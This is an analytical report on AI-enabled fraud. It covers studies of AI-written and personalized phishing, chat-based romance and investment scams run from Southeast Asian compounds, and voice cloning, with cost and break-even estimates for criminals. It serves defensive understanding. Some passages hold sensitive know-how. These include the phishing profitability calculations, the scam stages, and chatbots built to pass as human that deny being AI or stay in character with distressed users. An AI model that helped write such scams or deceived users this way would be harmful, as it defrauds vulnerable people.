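Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing on older people, but the trial can't show that age or AI made anyone more likely to click, because it had no younger group and no group that received hand-written phishing. It sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the participants but only 4.5% of the emails. The researchers call these people "compromised", although they lost nothing and entered no passwords. The emails were templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity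 event, and didn't use facts about the recipient. The 4.5% rate is close to the 3.7% for generic AI-written mail in Braunschweig. Participants knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more cautious.

### Which details persuade

University staff have web pages about their work, but ordinary individuals more often share information about themselves on social media. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) tested how well a criminal could use public Instagram posts to write personalized phishing emails. The study randomly sampled 200 public profiles from a pool of 10,000 and had five language models write 17,916 emails based on the posts. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, because additional posts added little new information.

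For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send these emails to the people they were written for. Instead, they recruited 70 Americans online to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75, and real phishing emails from an industry database averaged 4.44. Ordinary office emails from the archive of the energy company Enron scored about 3, so the raters found the AI-written phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine mail.

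This gap probably overstates AI's advantage. The industry database contains only phishing that people recognized and reported, so the most convincing messages may be missing. The raters also couldn't check the personal details, since the emails weren't about them. In a typical email, only one or two facts came from the target's posts. The models made up most of the other names and places, which the target might have noticed.

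*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 180 American workers, who named their employer, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each of them eight phishing emails using varying amounts of this information. For each email, participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

| Information in the email | Would open the link |
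|---|---|
| Employer only | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 36.4% |
| Plus duties | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and project | 43.0% |

Only the last step differed clearly from the first. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and more than a third of their answers were still "open the link", so the percentages can't represent real behavior. The differences between rows are more informative. Even with details that no stranger could easily find, the share of "open the link" answers rose by a factor of only 1.35.

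The participants' explanations show why more detail doesn't always help. Of 329 comments about whether a message fitted the person's work, 220 described a good fit and 109 a bad one. One participant rejected a message that mentioned lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". People were also suspicious of messages sent through the wrong channel, such as an email about something colleagues would normally settle by chat or telephone. A model that invents details, as the models in the Instagram study did, may get such things wrong.

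Facts about relationships are the most persuasive and the hardest to find through a web search. In the older experiment that Herley cited, personalized messages used information from social networks and worked far better than generic ones. A criminal who has broken into a mailbox can read about the owner's coworkers and projects, so personalization by AI becomes more dangerous to the owner's contacts.

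### What filters catch

Czybik and colleagues also found that, without their special arrangement, the university's commercial spam filter would have flagged 1 of 3,949 messages. Each message was worded differently, so the filter had no repeated text to recognize. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, the emails to volunteers had to pass ordinary spam filters. The filters blocked some emails copied from old spam during preparation, but none written by AI.

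Neither result shows that filters are useless against criminals, because filters also check the sender's history and the site behind a link, and the links in these tests led to harmless pages. A criminal's site starts to collect complaints as soon as victims notice it. The Braunschweig messages also came from a limited set of invented senders, and Czybik and colleagues point out that a filter could have caught the messages by sender name once somebody noticed the pattern.

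Language models can also filter out phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, of which 363 were phishing or spam. It identified 97% of those 363 and mistook no legitimate email for phishing. Claude recognized all of the AI-written emails from the volunteer experiment, while GPT-4o recognized only 15%, so the choice of model evidently mattered a great deal in 2024.

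The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have had about a 5% chance of passing all 18. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that phishing makes up about 1% of email. At that rate, a filter that flags 2% of legitimate messages raises two false alarms for every phishing email it catches, and people soon learn to ignore it. Screening would cost $0.003 to $0.009 per email at the prices the researchers used. That is several times less than the $0.03 it cost to personalize a phishing email in Braunschweig, but the defender has to screen legitimate mail as well.

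### When personalizing pays

A criminal who already sends generic phishing messages could personalize them at a cost of c per message. Whether this would be profitable depends on what limits the business.

A criminal with a short list of addresses, such as the staff of one organization, wants to get as much as possible out of each. If personalization raises the click rate by g, and an average click is worth v dollars, each message brings in g·v more and costs c more. Personalizing pays when

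v > c / g

With the headline figures from Braunschweig, the added cost of personalizing a message (c) is $0.03 and the gain in click rate (g) is about 0.06 (10% minus 4%), so personalizing is worthwhile if a click is worth more than $0.50. Among people with profiles, g is 0.045 and the threshold is $0.66. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish earns $136, a figure from an industry website, and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks succeed, a range taken from the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers. A click would then be worth between $0.82 and $10.74. These inputs are weak, but even the lowest value is above both thresholds, so on these figures a criminal should personalize.

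People can also personalize phishing messages by hand. Seven minutes of work on a message costs $0.26 at the worldwide average wage of $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use. In the Braunschweig experiment, hand-written messages got 13.8 more clicks per hundred than automated ones, so the extra $0.23 per message would pay off once a click was worth more than about $1.70. Few people at that wage could match a specialist in phishing, but by this calculation the small models in the experiment wouldn't have replaced capable human scammers.

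Someone who phishes the general public is in a different position. Addresses of ordinary individuals are plentiful, and the expense lies mainly in getting messages delivered. If delivery costs d per message and personalization multiplies the click rate by m, the cost of one click falls only when

d > c / (m − 1)

A criminal choosing between generic and personalized messages only needs to compare their cost per click, so the value of a click doesn't matter. If personalizing costs $0.03 per message and multiplies the click rate by 2.5, it pays when delivery costs more than $0.02 per message. If it multiplies the click rate by 1.5, delivery has to cost more than $0.06. Heiding and colleagues estimate that delivery costs about $0.01 for email, since a new web domain costs about a dollar and filters start to block it after roughly a hundred messages. At that price, a dollar buys 100 generic messages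 or 25 personalized ones. At the click rates of the Braunschweig staff who had profiles, the generic messages get about 5.9 clicks and the personalized ones 2.6. A criminal with unlimited addresses would therefore get more clicks for the same money by leaving out facts about the recipient.

This conclusion could easily change. If delivery costs $0.01 per message and personalization adds $0.03, personalized messages pay only if they work more than 4 times as well as generic ones. Among people with profiles, the researcher's hand-written messages worked 4.1 times as well, so a program that wrote as well as the researcher would just about reach that threshold. Cheaper AI would lower the threshold. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of writing one email at $0.002 to $0.004, although the text lengths and prices in their paper work out at about $0.012 for GPT-4. The threshold would be 1.4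 times at $0.004 and 2.2 times at $0.012, not counting the cost of collecting the posts.

Filters could also give personalized messages an advantage. If they stopped half of the generic messages but none of the personalized ones, the effective ratio would double, from 1.8 to 3.6. But a criminal doesn't need personal facts to get past a filter that looks for repeated text. As Heiding and Lermen point out, a model can produce thousands of differently worded versions of the same generic email at negligible cost. This use of AI is cheaper than personalization and may well be more important for the general public.

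Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the system costs $16,120. Assuming the volunteers' click rate of 54%, they calculate that a criminal on the worldwide average wage would recover this cost after emailing between 2,832 and 45,860 people, depending on the share of clicks that succeed. At the Braunschweig click rate of 10.4%, with everything else unchanged, the criminal would have to email about 16,000 people in the best case and 66,000 in the middle case, and would lose money on every message in the worst case. Large criminal groups send far more than 66,000 messages, so the development cost would stop only small groups, and it falls as AI writes more of the software.

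### From a click to a loss

None of these experiments followed people beyond the click, and some people click out of curiosity and leave. In real phishing, the victim also has to believe the fake website and type in a password or card number. The criminal then has to use it before the victim or the bank reacts.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang et al., 2020) measured the later steps in real attacks, using data that PayPal and Google helped to analyze. Over a year, the study recorded 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages, at least 7.4% of whom gave up their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim, and a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims.

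A criminal text-message operation produced a similar figure. According to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, people clicked on its links 13 million times in seven months of 2023 and 2024, and 884,000 entered their card details, or 6.8% of clicks. Fewer people would have lost money, since the criminals wouldn't have managed to charge every card.

Personalization in Braunschweig produced 4.5 extra clicks per hundred messages. If about 7% of clicks lead to a theft, that would mean about three additional victims per thousand recipients. The number could be lower, because people who click on a conference invitation may stop when the next page asks for a password. It could be higher if a message that mentions their name and job makes them trust the website too. No published experiment has measured which effect is stronger, although the share of clicks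 that lead to theft matters as much as the click rate.

Many thefts also fail at a later stage. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. When a thief does use a stolen password or card, the bank often refunds the customer. Some logins use a passkey instead of a password. A passkey is stored on a device and tied to the real site, so nobody can type it into a fake one.

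### What criminals have done with it so far

The text-message operation is the best-documented recent case of phishing against ordinary individuals, thanks to an investigation by reporters and security researchers. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK (2026) describes how its reporters posed as a novice scammer, attended a four-week fraud course, joined the criminals' chat groups, and took apart Magic Cat, the software behind the messages. Its developer, known as Darcula, rented it for a few hundred dollars a week to other criminals, who sent the texts from racks of phones. Some boasted of sending tens of thousands a day.

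This business relies on volume. A criminal who rents the software for $300 a week and sends 20,000 messages a day pays about a fifth of a cent per message for it. Phones, SIM cards and labor add to that, but $0.03 for personalization would probably still add a lot to the cost of each message. By the break-even above, such a criminal has little reason to look up each recipient.

The sellers do use AI, however. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims*, the Darcula kit gained a generative AI feature for customizing text-message campaigns, and about 600 criminal groups were using its infrastructure. Customizing a campaign means adapting it to a language, brand or country, which costs almost nothing per recipient and requires no facts about the person who reads it.

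Darcula's operation went quiet after the exposure, but card theft continued. The security news site Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported in August that a successor called Magic Mouse was stealing the details of at least 650,000 cards a month, according to the Norwegian security firm Mnemonic. That is about five times Darcula's rate. The report doesn't attribute the growth to AI, and customers switching from a competitor would explain part of it.

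Other figures for criminal use are harder to interpret. *SoK* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report that found signs of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it examined. If that is even roughly right, AI-written phishing is already normal, although few victims mention AI in their complaints. But nobody can reliably tell from a text whether a model wrote it. In the tests by Heiding and colleagues, models were worse at detecting AI-written text than at recognizing phishing, and they identified text from older models more easily than text from newer ones. A generic email would also count as showing signs of AI if a model had only corrected its grammar, though in Braunschweig such an email did no better than a hand-written one.

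Chen and colleagues also cite click rates of up to 54% for "AI-enabled phishing operations", compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures almost certainly come from Heiding and colleagues' experiment with 101 volunteers, which found the same percentages, and not from criminal operations. The survey also puts reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models at $10.3 million, which matches the FBI's total for phishing complaints that mention AI in any form. Neither number measures how often criminals use AI to research ordinary individuals before writing to them. A count of how many messages in a few confiscated mailing campaigns contained correct facts about the recipient would be better evidence.

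## Romance and investment scams run by chat

Phishing messages work within hours or not at all, while romance and investment scams take weeks of conversation and cost their victims far more. Investment fraud alone accounted for 41% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The two scams often merge into one scheme, in which a stranger becomes a friend or lover and then recommends an investment. This is commonly called "pig butchering", though some researchers say "romance-baiting" because the older name degrades the victims. It is an authorized payment scam, meaning that victims send the money themselves, so the criminals don't need a stolen password, but they do need someone to keep up the conversation, which a language model can do.

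### Hook, line and sinker

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the work in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers call the three stages of the scam hook, line and sinker.

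In the hook stage, workers contact strangers in bulk, often through a fake dating profile or a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. Within the first few conversations, workers must learn each person's name, age, job, family background and investment experience. The team then decides whom to pursue and moves those people to an encrypted app, where the dating site can no longer see the messages.

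The line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker follows a script, writing every day as someone attractive and self-made. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because few men would ask about the details and the job explained her money. The worker brings up investing gradually, as advice from a friend who has made money from it.

Once the victim trusts the character, the worker must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who persuades the victim to open an account on a fake trading site. Scammers can buy a copy of such a site for a little over $200. The site shows large profits and often pays out a small withdrawal, which makes it look genuine. When the victim later tries to withdraw a large sum, the scammers demand invented fees or claim a system error until the victim runs out of money or gives up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

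### The workforce

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam center in Myanmar, where he had four days to make each target fall in love with "Ella", supposedly a 28-year-old Singaporean. He told the Associated Press (*US tech powers global scam industry*, 2026) that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in one month.

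Hundreds of thousands of people are forced to work in this industry, according to Fortune (2025), many of them sending messages for 12 to 16 hours a day. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built compounds with offices and dormitories, and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. Workers who miss their quotas face violence, and managers keep them in debt by overcharging for basic amenities. Americans lose an estimated $10 billion a year to Southeast Asian scam centers, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026).

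Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and figures that personnel staff confirmed. In this division, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and line stages, and the other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. This is one division among hundreds of sites, but across all the interviews, low-level workers always handled the first two stages.

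### What language models already do

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in victims' messages and asked for replies. They also used it to rewrite drafts in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional, and to translate into languages they didn't speak. Fewer than 35% mentioned more automated uses, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None described a fully automated scam. The insiders said this was because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model's output.

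Reports from AI developers agree with this picture up to early 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the criminals it banned, including a network apparently based in Cambodia, were adding AI to their existing methods. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described a Telegram bot that wrote emotionally intelligent replies for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. In both cases a person still did the chatting. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian town of Poipet that used ChatGPT to generate and translate messages and to record employees' debts and fines. The network may have interacted with hundreds of people across its scams. Some of its messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

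These reports cover only the operations that developers noticed on their own services, so they omit criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

### Can a program earn trust?

Gressel and colleagues tested the middle stage with volunteers, mostly from a university community. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each volunteer would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was a language model, with software that delayed its replies, split up long messages, added small typos and restarted the conversation after long silences. Both partners followed agendas based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

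Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They rated the model higher than the human on a combined trust score (p = 0.007, meaning a gap that large would occur by chance alone less than 1% of the time) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The model persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent ten people who complied with the model's request and four who complied with the human's. Each volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with both. Chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Installing a free app also costs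 nothing, so the 46% doesn't show how many people would hand over savings.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and experienced scammers would probably do better. But a worker with 100 conversations in a 14-hour shift has about eight minutes for each person, while a model can answer everyone promptly. Several volunteers praised this attentiveness. The experiment is good evidence that models available in early 2025, which were much weaker than current ones, could keep a stranger's trust for a week, but it is weak evidence that they outdo professional scammers.

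When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but people may also be able to recognize a chatbot once they know to look for one. During the week, one volunteer asked whether her partner was using AI and believed the denial.

### How far could the cost fall?

Suppose the cost of a scam follows headcount, and software takes over all the work of the hook and the line for nothing. Then 13% of the cost remains, and the cost per victim falls by a factor of at most

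1 / 0.13 ≈ 7.7

This is a ceiling, and the real saving would be smaller. Captive workers cost less than senior specialists, so replacing 87% of the staff would save less than 87% of the payroll. An operation also has costs besides staff. The table shows the ceiling under different assumptions about relative pay and non-staff costs.

| Costs other than staff, as a share of the total | Senior staff cost the same as juniors | Senior staff cost 3 times as much | Senior staff cost 5 times as much |
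|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| A quarter | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Nobody has published a scam company's accounts, so the right cell is unknown, but any plausible one is well short of 7.7.

Among the other costs, fake trading sites are trivial at $200 each, and laundering is larger. If launderers charge a percentage of what they move, as money mules do, cheaper conversation doesn't reduce the charge on each stolen dollar. Operators also pay for protection. The Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* cites a US Treasury finding that an armed militia guarded KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, and profited by leasing land to criminal syndicates. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, lists political protection among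 the things that let scam centers grow. Some of this cost would shrink along with the workforce, because a syndicate without hundreds of typists needs fewer beds and guards.

Software may already cost less than captive workers. An automated dating operation that Anthropic exposed in 2026 sent each user about 94 messages in two weeks, or nearly seven a day. At that rate, software that talks to 100 people costs about $7 a day if each message costs one cent, and about $34 if each costs five cents. Scammers have to recruit, feed, house and guard a captive worker who handles the same 100 people, so the insiders' remark that forced labor was cheaper is believable at five cents a message but much less so at one.

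### Was labor holding the scammers back?

The best evidence that workers' time limited these scams is that operators drop anyone who has limited means, answers rarely, keeps raising doubts or doesn't warm to the character. Koorimannil's records also support this, since a worker who reaches 50,000 strangers a month can talk to only about 100 a shift.

A shortage of senior specialists would also lead operators to discard poorer targets, because a specialist's time is best spent on the richest victims. But it wouldn't explain why operators drop people so early for slow replies or stubborn doubts. Those people use up chat time, but most would never reach a specialist.

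Takings per worker also suggest that more workers meant more money. Vietnamese police charged 89 people in October 2026 over romance scams run from a hotel since June, and estimated the takings at nearly $2 million, according to Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*. That is over $5,000 a month for each person charged. An additional worker may bring in less than the average, but groups that take in this much per person have a strong reason to recruit.

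The difficulty of cashing out seems to limit these scams less than it limits thefts from bank accounts. Victims often pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse those payments. Scammers can also buy laundering services. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that Chinese-language marketplaces connect scammers with launderers (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). She said that when Huione, one of the biggest of these marketplaces, lost its access to the American financial system, its vendors carried on elsewhere with little interruption.

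The same testimony shows that money flowing into these scams drops during the week of Chinese New Year. Victims in Ohio don't stop for the holiday, so the income evidently depends on the scams' workers being on the job. The drop doesn't show which workers it depends on, because launderers and senior specialists also take the week off.

Chat labor was therefore probably the limiting step, but if software did that work, another step would become the limit. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the sinker, the closing stage, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. If software delivered seven times as many trusting victims, these specialists would have seven times as many closings to handle. AI can help them too, and those in one Cambodian operation already used ChatGPT to write their pressure messages. Finding receptive people could also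 become the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concluded that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches its targets, for example through paid social media advertisements, however much AI it uses for other tasks.

### People who used to be dropped

A worker who can keep only 100 conversations going must give up a richer target to keep a poorer one, so operators drop people who might have yielded a small profit. Software has no such limit, which makes a target worth keeping whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of the messages.

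Suppose a worker costs $30 a day and talks to 100 people, and one in 200 of those kept talking for four weeks eventually pays. Each four-week conversation costs $8.40, so the operation breaks even when the average payer yields $1,680 after the specialist's and launderer's shares. With software at one cent a message and the dating operation's pace, each conversation costs $1.89 and the break-even amount falls to about $380. The wage and the one-in-200 rate are guesses, but they matter less than the ratio between the two break-even amounts, which is more than four and doesn't depend on how many people pay.

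People who could lose $500 or $1,000 fall between the two thresholds. The median loss to any kind of scam in Gallup's survey was $500, so this range includes many ordinary people. Some of them were protected without knowing it, because a scammer judged from their job that they weren't worth a month of work.

Two operations from 2026 are examples of scams for smaller sums. The first, which OpenAI called "Date Bait", was very likely run from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed the men on to Telegram. There a human "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or supporting a chosen woman in a contest. One victim received a demand for 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000 but was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time. OpenAI estimated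 that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggested that it took in thousands of dollars a day. If it had 300 victims a month and took in $5,000 a day, the average victim lost $500.

Automation went much further in the second operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as entirely human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins. Some told the characters about serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character.

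Unlike an investment scam, the studio's business had no sinker, or last stage. Users paid a little at a time for the conversation itself, so the studio needed no senior specialist, fake trading site or launderer of the usual kind. The 7.7-fold ceiling is based on scams that keep this stage. Without it, a business can make money from people who have only a few dollars a week to lose, and it has little reason to choose among them. Anthropic doesn't say how much the studio earned. The harm per person is far smaller than in an investment scam, though a lonely person may pay for months.

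AI could also help scammers return to people they have already robbed, because it makes chatting less work. A second operation in OpenAI's report on "Date Bait" posed as law firms that recover money for scam victims, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, according to ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. The average of over $130,000 per complaint probably includes what many victims lost in the original scam.

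### Estimates of AI-linked revenue

Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams of all kinds took in $17 billion worldwide in 2025. It had traced $14 billion by January 2026 and expects to find the rest, as it has in earlier years. To measure AI's contribution, it looked for scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had sent money to Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfakes or language models. These operations took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others.

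The 4.5-fold gap can't show that AI makes scams more effective, although Burns Koven reads it as a sign that it does. The second group includes any operation that paid for its AI tools by card or used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, as all 34 of the insiders did. Operations that were already large may also be more likely to buy specialist software. By the same method, scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as "effective" in dollar terms as scams that didn't, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A phishing kit is not a plausible cause of a 688-fold increase in income, so the method's results must reflect the size of the buyers. Chainalysis also sells the tracing service that its testimony urged the government to use.

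Its figures do give some indication of how the AI-linked scams earn more. Their median revenue was $4,838 a day and they received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with $518 and 3.89 for the others. That works out to about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others, though dividing a median by an average is crude, so only the similarity is informative. The buyers of AI tools collected many more payments of about the same size. AI helping operators handle more victims would produce this pattern, but so would employing more people.

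At the Associated Press's request, the company TRM Labs traced the buyers of specialized scam software built on ChatGPT, Gemini and other models, and found that they had taken in tens of millions of dollars. This total includes all the money the buyers received, whether or not the software helped them get it.

### Raids and replacement

Governments have acted against the compounds and online accounts that scammers use. Myanmar's military began demolishing KK Park, a scam compound, in October 2025, and the US Justice Department set up a Scam Center Strike Force the next month. Over four days in May 2026, the Strike Force and technology companies disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts. Cambodia ran a year-long crackdown and declared in August 2026 that no scam compounds remained.

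Most of the operators have moved. Satellite images show at least 25 compounds in Myanmar that appeared or grew after the demolition campaign began. Recruiters on Telegram were still advertising scam jobs in October 2026. Le reports that applicants increasingly apply voluntarily, and that some post résumés listing the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have led. The hotel group in Vietnam had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person operation there would cost less than $4,000 to start, because data, scripts and money laundering are available as services.

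Small groups that hire willing workers can't force them to work 16 hours a day, so they pay more for labor per conversation than groups that use captives. They also have the most to gain from software that leaves nothing for the police to find in a hotel. Raids may therefore speed up automation, as Gressel and colleagues expect. The change would show up early in job advertisements. If software is replacing the typists, offers to people with no experience should become rarer well before offers to experienced closers do. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, has collected 4,991 of these advertisements from 2023 to 2026.

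## Cloned voices and faked video

Software can now copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording, or make a video of a real person appearing to say things they never said. Criminals use it in three kinds of fraud. In a fake emergency call, a scammer uses a relative's cloned voice to beg for money. In a faked endorsement or order, a celebrity seems to recommend an investment, or an official seems to demand a payment. In the third kind, an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps by itself) phones people and runs an ordinary scam in a synthetic voice, which doesn't have to be copied from a real person.

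### What each fraud needs

| | Cloned relative | Faked celebrity or official | AI agent making calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or face | A recording of one relative (per target) | Public footage of a famous person (once) | A ready-made synthetic voice (once) |
| Way to reach the victim | The phone number of someone who loves that person (per target) | An advertising account (per campaign) | Phone numbers in bulk (per target, but cheap) |
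| Conversation | Minutes to hours (per target) | Only with people who respond | Software, at cents per minute (per target) |

Cloning a voice costs almost nothing. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 for the audio, or less than a cent per voter. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), the magician used ElevenLabs, which sells instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

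Unlike a clone of the president's voice, which works on any voter, a clone of someone's daughter works only on people who know her. The scammer has to find a recording of the daughter, learn who her mother is and get the mother's phone number. In the older version of this fraud, which takes no such research, a stranger phones older people at random, sobs "Grandma, it's me", and waits for the victim to supply a name.

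Researching a family by hand pays only if a cloned call succeeds much more often than an old-style one. Suppose a caller earns $2.25 an hour, the worldwide average wage used earlier for phishing, and a call takes three minutes. An old-style call then costs about $0.11. If finding a recording and matching it to a relative's number takes another ten minutes, a cloned call costs about $0.49 and has to succeed more than 4.3 times as often. If software could do the research for $0.03, the price of a personalized email in Braunschweig, the call would have to succeed only 1.3 times as often. The times are guesses, but they show that the fraud's future depends more on cheaper matching of families than on better clones. Software can only match public information, though. The Braunschweig search found nothing about 48% of the staff, and this fraud also requires a relative to have posted a recording.

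### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, using two short recordings of each. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that AI might be involved. The median listener said "same person" for 83% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. In a second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

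With that accuracy, listening provides little protection. Suppose a woman thinks an urgent call is as likely to be fake as genuine, and then the voice sounds real to her. The chance that it is fake falls only to

0.392 / (0.392 + 0.674) ≈ 37%

where 0.392 is the share of clones that listeners took for real and 0.674 the share of real voices that they did.

Other experiments have also found that commercial voice clones are hard to spot. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones of 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of audio, and 40 voices that ElevenLabs invented without copying anyone. Listeners could usually pick out the invented voices, but they judged the clones to be human about as often as they did the real voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, including the real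 ones, which probably made the task harder.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest study, with 35,532 judgments by 1,768 players of an online listening game. It covered 138 speech systems, many older or weaker than the commercial services.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes recognized as fake | Real voices recognized as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
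| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented voices added | 50 | 30% for clones, 61% for invented voices | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 1,768 | 61% | 64% |

Müller and Choong compare their results with a similar game from 2021. Players spotted fakes about as often as before, but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real recordings. That is plausible, but two of the three collections of genuine speech in the new game appeared after 2021, so players may also have heard harder examples.

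*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the most realistic material, the opening lines of scam calls. Its 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the human clips came from two people reading scripts with the "ums" written in, and participants mostly took those clips for AI. Stilted reading could explain that mistake as well as good synthesis could.

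In all of these experiments the listeners were strangers to the speakers, while the victim of a fake emergency call has known the voice for years. The evidence on familiar voices is thin and conflicting. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of a friend's voice as less trustworthy than recordings, or about equally trustworthy, whereas strangers tended to prefer the clones. This suggests that friends notice some difference. But Hope McVean, a doctoral student writing for CREST, a British center for security research, found that 120 listeners recognized fakes of Donald Trump less often (63% of the time) than fakes of a less famous YouTuber (about 73%). With only two speakers, the difference could come from how well each voice can be cloned.

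*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to the real fraud. Seven pairs of relatives or friends took part. One member of each pair volunteered a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice that seemed to come from a trusted number. The combination was highly persuasive, but the trusted number may explain much of the effect. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues phoned 3,000 unsuspecting people at a university without using cloned voices, and a faked caller ID made them more likely to give up private information.

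### Emergency calls

Americans reported losing about $5 million to AI "distress" scams in 2025, or about one dollar in every 4,000 of the losses reported to the FBI. The AI label was new that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. SecureWorld's *FBI* reports that scammers now impersonate a wider range of relatives and friends, not only grandchildren.

Like the other AI-labeled totals, this one depends on victims' guesses about whether AI was involved. But under-reporting alone can't make this a large fraud. At the 20% reporting rate that Gallup found for large losses, the true total would be near $25 million. Real losses would have to be more than 130 times the reported ones to reach even 1% of Gallup's $68 billion.

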